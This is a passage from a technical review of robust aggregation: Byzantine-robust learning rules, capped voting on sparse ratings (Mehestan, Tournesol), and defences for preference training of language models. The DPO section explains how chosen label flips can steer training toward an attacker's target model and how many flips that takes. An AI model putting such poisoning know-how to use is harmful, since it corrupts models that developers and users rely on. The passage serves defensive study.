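Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compared several rules by how closely they recover the average honest update. They looked for the smallest κ for which, whatever the hostile participants send,

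(distance from the honest average)² ≤ κ · (variance of the honest updates)

If f of the n participants are hostile, no rule can have a κ (its worst-case squared error relative to the variance of the honest updates) below f/(n − 2f). With 10% hostile participants, this minimum is 0.125, so even the best rule can be off by about a third of the honest updates' standard deviation. The error can be removed entirely only if the honest participants agree.

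The trimmed mean is within a constant factor of the minimum. The coefficients found for the median, the geometric median and Krum stay near 1 or above even when the hostile share is tiny. The divided group shows why, since its median is 10 before any colluder joins, already 0.9 standard deviations from the honest mean of 46.4. Whether this gap is an error depends on the purpose, since someone who wants the majority's position would call 10 correct.

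Allouah, Gupta and colleagues suggest fixing this with nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. Another rule then combines the mixed updates. In the divided example, mixing turns each 10 into 46.4 and each 90 into 60.9. The median of the mixed scores is 60.9, which is much closer to the honest mean than the plain median of 90 is.

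Mixing also works perfectly when the three colluders report 0, because every honest score becomes 69. But if they report 60, the median after mixing is 64.2, slightly worse than the plain median, even though mixing improves the worst-case guarantee.

The team tested mixing on handwritten digits with 17 participants, four of them hostile. Honest participants held very different proportions of each digit, so their updates disagreed strongly. With no attack, ordinary averaging reached 98% accuracy. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks.

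| Rule | Alone | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 75% |

Krum alone did no better than random guessing among ten digits. The median and trimmed mean also did far worse than in Yin and colleagues' experiments, where each machine had a random sample of the same data. Disagreement doesn't explain the whole difference, because a larger share of machines was hostile here and the attacks were stronger. Mixing didn't always help. Under one attack, the geometric median reached 92% accuracy without it and 81% with it.

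Krum can also go wrong when honest participants are almost evenly split, which is the divided-population problem again. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. Applied to 100 participants, it has 49 honest ones sending one update and 41 sending another. If the ten hostile participants copy the smaller group, it grows to 51 and Krum picks its update.

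Bareilles and colleagues also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum averages several of the updates that Krum scores best, and practitioners often prefer it to Krum. With 100 participants, ten of them hostile, the paper's formulas put κ between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum with 90 updates averaged. These ranges overlap, so the bounds don't prove that MultiKrum is better at this setting, although it did better in earlier experiments.

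### When fewer than half is enough

Disagreement can also lower the breakdown point itself. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the variance of the honest gradients grow as the model moves away from its best fit:

variance ≤ G² + B² · (size of the average honest gradient)²

G measures disagreement that remains even at the best fit, and B measures how fast disagreement grows away from it. They proved that the breakdown point is then

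1 / (2 + B²)

The breakdown point is the usual one half if B is 0, a third if B is 1 and a sixth if B is 2. Below it, the unavoidable error still grows with G² and with the share of hostile contributors.

The proof again uses two worlds that give the rule identical inputs, but here most participants in both are honest and hardly care which model they get. Two smaller groups of equal size, one honest and one hostile, care strongly and want different models. Since the majority is nearly indifferent, the honest optimum lies close to what the honest small group wants. The inputs are the same whichever group is honest, so the rule's output can be very far from that optimum even with an honest majority.

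Human feedback on obscure subjects can have a similar structure, and a hostile group then only has to match the few honest people with strong views.

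## Limiting each contributor's influence when ratings are sparse

When contributors choose what to rate from a large collection, most items get few ratings, so a few accounts can decide an item's score even if that score is the median of its ratings.

Suppose 5,000 honest contributors each rate 40 videos out of 100,000, on a scale from −100 to 100. Each video gets two ratings on average, but many get none because people favour popular ones. One obscure video has two honest ratings, −20 and −10, so its median is −15. Three colluders then rate it 100. They are only 0.06% of contributors, but they supply three of the video's five ratings, so the median rises to 100.

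Sparse ratings also make it harder to correct for differences in how people use the scale. If everyone rated everything, a harsh contributor would lower every item's score equally. When each person rates only a few items, an item's score depends partly on who happened to rate it. Because people choose what to rate, these differences don't average out. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah and colleagues give the example of peer review, where reviewers tend to get papers close to their own expertise and some prefer papers that are easy to reject.

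### A cap on each contributor

Allouah and colleagues call an aggregation rule L-Lipschitz resilient if adding or removing one contributor never changes any item's score by more than L:

|score of item a with contributor n − score of item a without n| ≤ L

This must hold for every item and every possible set of ratings. F malicious contributors can then move an item's score by at most F · L, even if they are the only ones who rated it. The guarantee has no breakdown point, since the maximum damage grows in proportion to the number of attackers.

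A more general version gives contributors different voting weights and limits the change in score to L times the total change in weight. An account with a quarter of a vote can then change an item's score by at most L/4.

Neither the mean nor the median is Lipschitz resilient. A single extreme rating can move the mean anywhere. For the median, take any proposed cap L on one rating's influence, and suppose a million people rate an item 0 and another million rate it 2L. Any value from 0 to 2L could then be the median. In the proof, the median is defined as the one closest to zero, which is 0. One more rating of 2L moves the median to 2L, a change of twice the cap, and this happens however large the two equal groups are.

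On a scale with end points, both rules cap each contributor's influence, but the cap is too loose to be useful because one contributor can still move an unrated video from 0 to 100.

### A median with a default value

The quadratically regularised median has an adjustable cap. It is the value z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ |z − θₙ|

where θₙ is contributor n's rating and the sum covers everyone who rated the item. Without the first term, this is the ordinary median. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the result towards a default value of zero.

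As with the geometric median, each contributor pulls z towards their own rating with the same force, here one unit. The spring pulls back with a force of z/L. The result settles where the forces balance:

z = L · (number of ratings above z − number of ratings below z)

or else it comes to rest exactly on one of the ratings. A new contributor adds one unit of force, which can stretch the spring by at most L. Someone who switches from a very low rating to a very high one changes the force by two units, so they can move the result by up to 2L.

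Suppose L is 2. If one person rates a video 80, its score is 2, the same as if they had rated it 100. If ten people rate it 80, its score is 20. In general, when n contributors all give the same positive rating x, the score is the smaller of x and nL, so it takes 40 people rating the video 80 to bring its score up to 80.

| Ratings | Ordinary median | Regularised median (L = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One at 80 | 80 | 2 |
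| Ten at 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Forty at 80 | 80 | 80 |
| −20 and −10 | −15 | −4 |
| −20 and −10, plus three colluders at 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Six at 10 and five at 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Six at 10 and five at 90, plus two colluders at 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Ten at 80, plus three colluders at −100 | 80 | 14 |

On the obscure video, the three colluders now gain 6 points instead of 115. The rule also helps when honest people are divided, a case where two colluders moved the ordinary median from 10 to 90. However, the ordinary median does better in the last row, where the colluders have no effect on it but reduce the regularised median from 20 to 14.

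The cap also limits how much one account can change an item's score, but not its rank. If thousands of unrated videos have a score of zero, one account can put its favourite above all of them with a score of 2. It can do the same for any number of neglected videos, since the cap applies to each item separately. A website that sorts obscure items by score would therefore still need to require a minimum number of ratings before recommending one.

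### When people agree but use different scales

A rule could satisfy the cap by giving every item a score of zero, so Allouah and colleagues also require it to be sparsely unanimous. This means that, when ratings are honest, the rule recovers preferences everyone shares, even if each person rates only some items and uses their own scale. The definition assumes that any two contributors have rated at least two items in common, with each contributor scoring the two items differently, and that enough people have rated every item.

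In this example, all contributors agree about four videos, A, B, C and D. The cautious half rated A, B and C, and the emphatic half rated B, C and D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared view of quality | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cautious ratings | 4 | 5 | 6 | – |
| Emphatic ratings | – | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Average rating | 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

A has a higher average rating than B, although everyone thinks B is better. B's average is lower because the emphatic contributors gave it a low rating and never rated A.

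Allouah and colleagues proved that no method can, in general, put people's ratings on a common scale by adjusting each person's ratings without using anyone else's. One such method converts each person's lowest rating to 0 and their highest to 1. Suppose 100 videos have true qualities from 1 to 100, and each contributor rates the worst two and one other. The third video is always that person's highest, so it always becomes 1. The conversion therefore gives 98 videos the same score, although their qualities range from 3 to 100.

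### How Mehestan aligns the scales

Allouah and colleagues' algorithm, Mehestan, adjusts each person's rating scale by comparing their ratings with other people's ratings of the same items.

1. It converts each contributor's ratings to a range from 0 to 1. In the example, the cautious ratings become 0, 0.5 and 1, and the emphatic ones become 0, 0.33 and 1.
2. It compares the gaps between items that two people both rated. The gap between B and C is 0.5 for cautious contributors and 0.33 for emphatic ones. Each emphatic contributor therefore counts as a vote to multiply the cautious scale by 0.33/0.5, or two-thirds, and each cautious contributor counts as a vote to leave it alone. The average is five-sixths. By the same reasoning, the emphatic scale grows by a factor of 1.25.
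3. It shifts each person's scale up or down by the average remaining difference on shared items. Here the cautious ratings move down by 0.21 and the emphatic ones move up by 0.21.
4. It takes the regularised median of the adjusted ratings for each item.

After the third step, both groups put B at 0.21 and C at 0.63. A is at −0.21 and D is at 1.46. The gap between C and D is twice the gap between A and B, as it should be.

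If the second and third steps used an ordinary average, an attacker could shrink an honest contributor's scale until that person seemed almost indifferent between good and bad items. Mehestan instead finds a regularised median of the proposed adjustments, pulls in any that lie too far from it, and averages the results. The permitted distance widens as more people take part, so with enough contributors the result becomes the ordinary average.

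Because a contributor can affect a score both directly and through other people's scales, each robust step uses a cap of L/7. Allouah and colleagues proved that the combined effect is then at most L. They also proved that Mehestan recovers a shared preference if the number of ratings per item exceeds

(8/L) · (largest difference in quality / smallest difference)²

With L at 0.1, the four videos would need 1,280 ratings each. If the largest difference were 100 times the smallest, the formula would give 800,000. These numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. The last step alone still needs 103 ratings to bring D up to 1.46, because each rating can add only 0.1/7. Halving L doubles all these rating counts. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this trade-off.

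Real contributors are rarely unanimous. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can always recover a preference that a majority of active contributors, but not all of them, share.

### Tests on simulated contributors

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 items. The honest voters agreed on quality but used different scales. In the main test with attackers, each honest voter rated about 8% of the items. Half of them rated none of the best fifth of items, and the other half rated none of the worst fifth. The malicious voters rated every item, and all of them submitted the same set of random scores. If they were 10% of voters, they would have supplied about 58% of the ratings.

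The ordinary median failed to recover the true scores even without attackers, because it ignores differences between voters' scales. Mehestan recovered them once voters had rated enough items, while a median of individually converted scores did not. When ratings were extremely sparse, Mehestan did worse than this simpler method because too few people had rated the same items for it to align their scales.

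Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and made Mehestan much more resistant to the malicious voters. Without a cap, these voters could distort everyone's scale, and Mehestan did poorly. However, they submitted random scores, and an attacker who studied the algorithm and targeted particular items would probably do more damage.

### Solidago and the Tournesol platform

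A cap on each account does little against someone with a thousand accounts. With L at 2, fifty sybils are enough to lift an unrated video to 100. The video-comparison platform Tournesol therefore combines capped votes with identity checks. Its pipeline, Solidago, first assigns trust to contributors who verify an email address from a domain where many addresses are hard to get. Trusted contributors can then pass on some of their trust by vouching for others, as in social-graph defences.

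Solidago then turns trust into voting rights and limits the influence of unverified accounts. Suppose these accounts together could have at most a tenth of the weight of the verified contributors who rated the same video. If 50 verified people have rated it, a thousand fake accounts would together count for five votes. With L at 2, they could move the score by at most 10 points.

Contributors to Tournesol mostly compare videos instead of scoring them. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations*, they can also mark which of two videos is more reliable, clearer or more important, and the results go into a public dataset. Solidago uses a generalised Bradley-Terry model to turn each person's comparisons into individual scores. It then uses a version of Mehestan to align those scores and combines them robustly into the public scores that Tournesol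 uses for its recommendations.

Scoring each person separately matters for security. However many comparisons an account makes, they produce only one score per video, and the cap applies to that score. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, prove a different kind of cap for a model that learns scores from comparisons and direct ratings together. They treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. In the simplest version, adding, removing or changing one judgment moves the whole list of scores by a Euclidean distance of at most

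4 · σ² · R

where R is the largest value a judgment can take and σ sets how far scores may stray from their default. Halving σ makes the cap four times tighter, but the scores then fit the data less well. Since this cap applies to each judgment, an account that submits 500 of them has 500 times the allowance, unless the platform also limits judgments per account.

Under the same model, collecting both ratings and comparisons could reduce sparsity. Ratings are quick to give and can cover many items, while comparisons are better at separating the best ones. In simulations with a fixed budget, Fageot and colleagues found that using both worked better than using either alone when accuracy mattered most for the top-scoring items and the extra comparisons went to those items.

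There is less evidence for the full pipeline than for its parts. Allouah and colleagues used simulations to test the alignment and aggregation of scores, but not email checks or vouching. Tournesol is still in use and last updated its Firefox extension in May 2026. The extension adds the platform's recommendations to YouTube's home page and lets people compare videos they have just watched. In the extension's description, Tournesol asks for "a very large panel of citizens", which a system that caps votes needs in order to score more than the most popular videos.

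### What the cap costs

The regularised median protects neglected items by keeping their scores near the default, even when they deserve a high score. With L at 2, five people who sincerely rate a health video in a minority language at 80 bring its score to only 10. Five colluders who rate a scam at 80 also bring its score to 10, and raising L would help both groups equally.

The choice of default therefore matters. If a website recommends only videos that score above 50, it will hide any video that fewer than 26 people have rated, however good it is. A higher default would show more of these videos, but the scam would also start with a higher score.

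Voting rights can separate sincere contributors from colluders if only the sincere ones have passed an identity check. But people without a suitable email address or a trusted acquaintance lose influence along with the fake accounts. If the five people who rated the health video had a fifth of a vote each, they would raise its score by only 2 points.

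## Training on preferences so that a few false labels do less harm

A regularised median combines scores, but language model developers usually fit one model directly to everyone's preference pairs. Any protection then has to come from the training method. Developers can correct for mislabelled pairs, limit the weight of the pairs whose labels matter most, or estimate each contributor's rewards separately and combine the estimates with a median.

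### Corrections for random mistakes

Many robust versions of DPO assume that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong, whatever the pair. If a share p of honest labels favours response A, the share that the developer expects to see is

(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

A developer who knows ε can work backwards:

p = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose 80% of honest labels favour A and random mistakes flip 30% of all labels. The observed share favouring A falls to 62%, and the formula recovers the original 80%. A method called rDPO builds this correction into the training objective.

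The correction fails when someone chooses which labels to flip. Suppose an attacker flips 30% of the labels in the dataset but concentrates on one pair of responses, cutting A's share from 80% to 40%. The formula turns 40% into 25%, worsening the damage. On a pair that the attacker left alone, it turns 80% into 125%, so the fitted reward gap grows without limit. The formula multiplies any departure from the expected pattern by 1/(1 − 2ε), or 2.5 in this case. These departures are small when flips are random and the dataset is large, but an attacker can make them large.

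*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods by how hard each label pushes the model. In ordinary DPO, the push is one minus the probability the model already gives the label, so the least likely labels push hardest. The table shows the push when ε is 30%.

| Method | Model gives the label 10% | Model gives the label 50% | Model gives the label 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
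| DPO | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| cDPO | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 1.65 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| FA-DPO | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

cDPO lowers the model's confidence in a label once it exceeds 70%, which prevents overconfidence. Xu and colleagues' FA-DPO estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped, using the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is to the model, and the gap between their rewards. A pair with an estimated probability of 50% has no effect on training, and above 50% the model learns the opposite of the label.

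This describes honest mistakes better, since people are more likely to mislabel long or confusing answers. Xu and colleagues also list malicious changes among the causes of flipped labels, but an attacker can flip labels on short, clear pairs. Two of the three features also depend on the model being trained, which has learned from the same false labels.

### What a single flipped label does

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out exactly how a chosen flip affects DPO in a simple kind of model. A log-linear model describes each response by a list of features ψ and gives it a probability proportional to exp(θ · ψ), where θ is the list of weights that training adjusts. For one preference pair, let

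v = ψ(winner) − ψ(loser) and z = β · (θ · v − b)

Here β is the constant that sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and b records how strongly the starting model favoured the winner. DPO predicts that the winner wins with probability σ(z) and minimises −log σ(z). The gradient for this pair is therefore

−β · (1 − σ(z)) · v

Flipping the label swaps winner and loser, which reverses the signs of v and z. Since 1 − σ(−z) equals σ(z), the gradient becomes

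β · σ(z) · v

Subtracting the first gradient from the second leaves βv, which doesn't depend on the weights θ, so flipping the label shifts the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. The two gradients point in opposite directions, and their sizes, as multiples of βv, always add up to 1. For example, if the model gives the label a probability of 90%, the sizes are 0.1 for the label and 0.9 for its opposite. If the model gives it 20%, they are 0.8 and 0.2.

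To steer training towards a particular model, an attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts cancel the honest labels' pull away from that model. If no response's features have a length above 1, v has a length of at most 2, and the number of flips must be at least

G / (2β)

where G is the size of the total gradient on the clean dataset, measured at the attacker's target. If G is 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. This puts the earlier comparison of hostile and honest pushes on a firmer footing: G is small when few honest labels oppose the target, and it grows with the dataset when many do. The true number can be much higher, because the available shifts may point in the wrong directions. Yang and colleagues also prove a similar identity for reward models that are linear in their features. In more complex models the shift changes as training proceeds.

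### Dropping the pairs that could do the most damage

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use the same identity to defend against these attacks. They score each pair by the length of βv, which is the same whichever response the label favours. A developer can therefore calculate every score before training without knowing which labels are false. Their Trim-K method removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. K should be at least the number of labels the attacker flipped.

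The method makes no attempt to identify culprits, so a careful attacker cannot escape it by looking honest. But a high score only means that the two responses have very different features, and honest labels on such pairs may be especially informative. Soft-Trim-K therefore keeps these pairs and gives them less weight:

exp(−(K + 1 − rank) / c)

The pair with the highest score has rank 1, and c sets how sharply the weights fall. In the main experiments, K was 48,000 and c was 20,000, so the highest-scoring pair had a weight of 0.09, the pair halfway down the list had 0.30, and the last of the K pairs had almost 1. All other pairs keep their full weight.

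### What the guarantee is worth

The guarantee for Trim-K limits how far the gradient on the attacked, trimmed dataset can be from the gradient on the full clean dataset. Removing honest labels causes part of this error, even if nobody has attacked. False labels that survive the trimming cause the rest. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K highest scores, and δ the highest score among the pairs that remain. Then

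error from removing honest labels ≤ (S + Kδ) / N

error from surviving false labels ≤ Kδ / (N − K)

Ordinary DPO removes nothing, and K flips can shift its average gradient by at most S/N. The total for Trim-K exceeds this by

Kδ · (1/N + 1/(N − K))

which is never negative. The closed-form bound for Soft-Trim-K is never below S/N either.

Suppose an attacker flips the labels of 100 pairs in a dataset of 1,000. The 100 highest scores average 1.5, and the next highest is 1. The worst-case error is 0.15 without a defence, while the bounds for Trim-K add up to 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36. The actual error may be much smaller, and a sharper bound uses the real effect of removing the honest labels. But calculating that effect requires the clean labels, which a developer under attack doesn't have, so the case for trimming depends on the experiments.

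Yang and colleagues also prove that the error in the gradient does not build up indefinitely during training if the weights stay in a bounded region. If μ measures how strongly the objective curves in that region, the final weights are off by at most the gradient error divided by μ. Since μ can be tiny, they test versions with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting weights. The penalty raises the divisor to μ + λ but adds another error, because it pulls the weights toward their starting values even when the labels are clean. Developers can use the penalty with or without trimming.

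### Tests on three datasets

The main experiment used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset based on Reddit. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each trained model's probabilities diverged from those of a model trained on clean labels, using 100 possible responses to each prompt. Zero means that the two models are identical, so the divergence shows how close a model is to ordinary DPO but does not directly measure the quality of responses.

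| Method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Flips chosen to reach a target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

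The developer's method used the true value of ε or K in each case. rDPO came closest to the clean model under random flips but was furthest from it under the targeted attack. A related method, DR-DPO, gives less weight to labels that the model rates as unlikely, and it scored 1.066 under the same attack. Once a model starts to learn false labels, it can rate the honest ones as unlikely, so DR-DPO may give them less weight.

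Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes. Against the targeted attack it did worse than no defence, because the 48,000 pairs it deleted included only 42% of the false labels. Almost 28,000 of the deleted labels were honest, and the share of false labels in the remaining data fell only from 30% to 25%.

Most of the improvement against the targeted attack came from the penalty. The penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K brought it to 0.118. Removing the same number of pairs at random would have left it at about 0.127, so the scores helped a little. WDPO, a method designed for changes in the kind of data a model is given, had a lower divergence than any of these, at 0.103, but its divergence was 0.096 even without an attack.

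The team also ran the targeted attack on smaller samples of 6,000 pairs from three datasets: Stanford Human Preferences, the Anthropic comparisons used in several poisoning experiments, and UltraFeedback. These tests compared only two responses per prompt, so their results are not on the same scale as those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
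|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Stanford | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

Trim-K never beat ordinary DPO in this test without the penalty. With the penalty, both trimming methods beat ordinary DPO on all three datasets once the attacker had flipped at least 20% of the labels. When the attacker flipped only 5%, the penalty did more harm than the attack. The result at 5% matters because it would be unusual for an attacker to control a fifth of a large dataset, and the poisoning experiments on language models often used 5% or less.

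A developer must also guess K. When the true share of false labels was 20%, raising the assumed share from zero to 32% increased Trim-K's divergence on the Anthropic data from 0.082 to 0.110. With the penalty, the guess made little difference. Yang and colleagues also chose K by checking which value brought the model closest to one trained on clean labels, but a real developer has no such model to compare against. Without the penalty, the best value was zero, meaning no trimming, in 16 of 18 runs.

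The theory covers attackers who flip existing labels, but not those who add pairs or write the responses. It also applies only to log-linear models, although the team tried a small neural network with eight hidden units. At 30% false labels, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with the penalty and Trim-K. Recalculating the scores during training reduced the last figure to 0.106, but a language model with billions of parameters is a much harder case.

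### When contributors vote in their own interest

Trimming assumes that the dataset is correct apart from some false labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that contributors want different things and may exaggerate their preferences to get them. Each of k contributors has their own reward function, which is a weighted sum of known features, and the developer wants the model with the highest average reward across contributors.

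In their worst case, one strategic contributor makes an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating. Their smaller example involves the same kind of exaggeration. One contributor values only the first of two features, say detail, and another values only the second, say warmth. The model can answer in style A, with half a unit of each, or in style B, with three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both contributors report honestly, A gets an average reward of 0.5 and B gets 0.375, so A wins.

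Suppose the first contributor falsely claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. A's apparent average drops to 0.25 and B wins. The first contributor's real reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second contributor's falls from 0.5 to 0.

A strategyproof method would remove the incentive to do this, but it can produce much worse results. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result in voting theory from the 1970s, shows that when voters can have any preferences, a strategyproof voting rule must always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that every training method of this kind contains a voting rule, so the theorem applies to these methods too.

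Suppose ten contributors value responses on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method always follows the first contributor. The first values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method chooses A, with an average reward of 0.1, although B would give almost 1. A method that considers only two fixed options does equally badly if nobody likes either of them. In the worst case, a strategyproof method with k contributors therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited data. With 40 contributors, about as many as InstructGPT had, that is 2.5%.

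### A median of separately estimated rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that the model can set each feature anywhere within its range, regardless of the others. The achievable average feature values then fill a box. The example with styles A and B breaks this assumption, because no style offers both full detail and full warmth.

When the assumption holds, the best model for any set of reward weights raises each feature with a positive weight as far as possible and lowers each feature with a negative weight. If the developer knows the contributors' weights exactly and uses their median, a majority vote decides whether each feature goes up or down, so no contributor can gain by voting for the direction they don't want.

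In practice the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy comparisons. Their method, the pessimistic median, works as follows:

1. Estimate each contributor's reward weights from that person's comparisons alone.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the true weights. The region shrinks as the person labels more pairs.
3. Pick one point from every region and take the median of each weight. Repeat this for all possible choices of points to get the full set of plausible medians.
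4. Score each candidate model by its expected reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the model with the best score.

Estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. With d features and n comparisons per contributor, leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantees are

gain from lying ≤ κ · √(d/n)

loss of average reward ≤ √(d/k) + k · κ* · √(d/n)

κ measures how well a contributor's comparisons cover everything that any available model might do. Contributors can't influence it, because the developer chooses the pairs. κ* is the same measure for the best model only, taken for the contributor whose comparisons cover it least well.

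The term √(d/k) accounts for the loss from using a median when the goal is the highest average reward. This loss vanishes in a large group only if the median weight approaches the mean weight, as it does when opinions are spread symmetrically. Suppose 60% of contributors slightly want longer answers, with a weight of 0.1, and 40% strongly want shorter ones, with a weight of −1. The median favours longer answers however large the group is, although shorter ones would give a higher average reward.

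The remaining term grows with the number of contributors, so each of them has to label more pairs. With 100 contributors, ten features and κ* equal to 1, keeping this term at 0.1 would take ten million comparisons per person. This is an upper limit, so the real requirement may be far lower, but the formula guarantees little for a typical dataset.

### Collusion, sybils and sabotage

Strategyproofness only covers contributors who act alone, so groups can still gain by trading votes. In this example, each feature can be high (+1) or low (−1), and the numbers show how much each contributor wants it to be high.

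| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Reward if all vote honestly | Reward if Ana and Ben collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Ben | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Cal | −3 | −3 | 6 | −6 |

Honest voting sets each feature low by two votes to one. If Ana and Ben agree to vote for each other's favourite feature as well as their own, both features are set high. Ana and Ben each gain four points, Cal loses twelve, and the average reward falls from 0.67 to −0.67.

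As with a median of single scores, strategyproofness only rules out gains from lying. It does not protect against someone who votes sincerely from several accounts or a saboteur who truthfully asks for a worse model. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish their work from research on adversarial corruption, and their limit on lost reward covers only contributors who report honestly or follow their own best strategy.

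The median still gives its usual protection as long as hostile accounts are a minority and the estimates are accurate. A small hostile group can decide features on which honest people are almost evenly split, but it can't overturn a clear majority.

### Attackers who adapt as the model learns

These analyses assume that contributors submit all their labels before training begins. If a chatbot keeps learning from new feedback, attackers can watch how it changes and adjust their votes. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to calculate a certified bound, a proven limit on the damage that any such attacker can do.

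In their model, the system updates its parameters after every data point. Each point has a probability ε of coming from the attacker, who knows everything that has happened so far and can submit any value in a permitted range. If θ stands for the current parameters and θ′ for the parameters after the next update, the attacker's long-run average damage is at most the largest possible value of

damage(θ) + expected λ(θ′) − λ(θ)

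The defender can choose any function λ, and a good choice gives a tighter limit on the average damage. One can think of λ as the damage stored up in the current parameters. An attacker may do less damage now to store up more for later, but over a long period the rises and falls in λ cancel out. If immediate damage plus the expected rise in λ never exceeds 10, the long-run average damage can't exceed 10.

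For example, suppose a system estimates an average rating on a scale from −100 to 100 by updating

θ′ = θ + η · (rating − θ − σθ)

where η sets the size of each step and σ pulls the estimate towards zero. Honest ratings average 20, and a tenth of all ratings come from an attacker who wants the estimate as high as possible. Choosing λ(θ) = θ/(η(1 + σ)) gives a limit on the average estimate of

(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100) / (1 + σ) = 28 / (1 + σ)

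Without the pull towards zero, the attacker can raise the estimate from 20 to 28. With σ equal to 1, they can raise it only from 10 to 14, but the estimate is then half what it should be even without an attack. An attacker who always reports 100 already raises the estimate as far as possible, so adapting doesn't help in this simple case. Bose and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attackers did considerably more damage than those who had to commit in advance.

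They suggest choosing settings such as σ by weighing ordinary accuracy against the certified limit over many simulated datasets. How good the result is depends on how closely those simulations match the real feedback. The limit also depends on ε, a share of the data points, so an attacker who can open more accounts or vote more often weakens the limit.

The general formula applies to any update rule, but the largest value is usually too hard to compute. Bose and colleagues computed it for estimating averages and for linear models that sort data into two classes. Learning a linear reward function from A-or-B labels is a two-class problem, since the model only has to predict which response wins. The neural networks that developers use as reward models are not linear, and the researchers leave extending the work to nonlinear models for future research.

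## Bridging-based ranking: how Community Notes scores agreement across opposing raters

Medians, trimmed means and caps limit how much a minority can change a pooled result, but anyone who opens enough accounts can become the majority. Bridging-based ranking makes the number of supporters matter less, because it ranks items by their support among people who usually disagree. Its best-known use is Community Notes, in which users of X write and rate short notes that correct or add context to posts.

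### From opinion groups to a scale of viewpoints

Polis, an online tool for public consultation, applied the idea before X did. Participants vote on one another's statements, and Polis groups participants who tend to vote alike. It then promotes statements with high "group-informed consensus", or agreement across the groups (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, *Birdwatch*, 2022). Polis calculates this consensus by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in each group.

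Suppose one group has 90 members and another has 10. Statement A has the support of 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one, while statement B has the support of 60% of each. A simple vote count ranks A higher, with 83% support overall to B's 60%. The Polis measure multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, so it ranks B higher, with 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to A's 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

Community Notes started in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot project at Twitter (now X). At first a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84% of its raters, so a large group of allies could get a note published by all rating it helpful. On 28 February 2022, Twitter switched to a bridging algorithm that Wojcik and colleagues had developed there. The algorithm gives each rater a position on a continuous scale instead of sorting raters into groups. The term "bridging-based ranking" comes from a white paper that cited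 Birdwatch as an example. In 2023, Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn extended the concept to recommender systems and governance.

Meta now uses X's open-source algorithm for notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, TikTok has a similar system called Footnotes, and YouTube began a pilot in June 2024 (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*). X publishes its code and ratings, but Meta and TikTok don't give researchers access to their data, so nearly all the evidence comes from X.

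### How the algorithm scores a note

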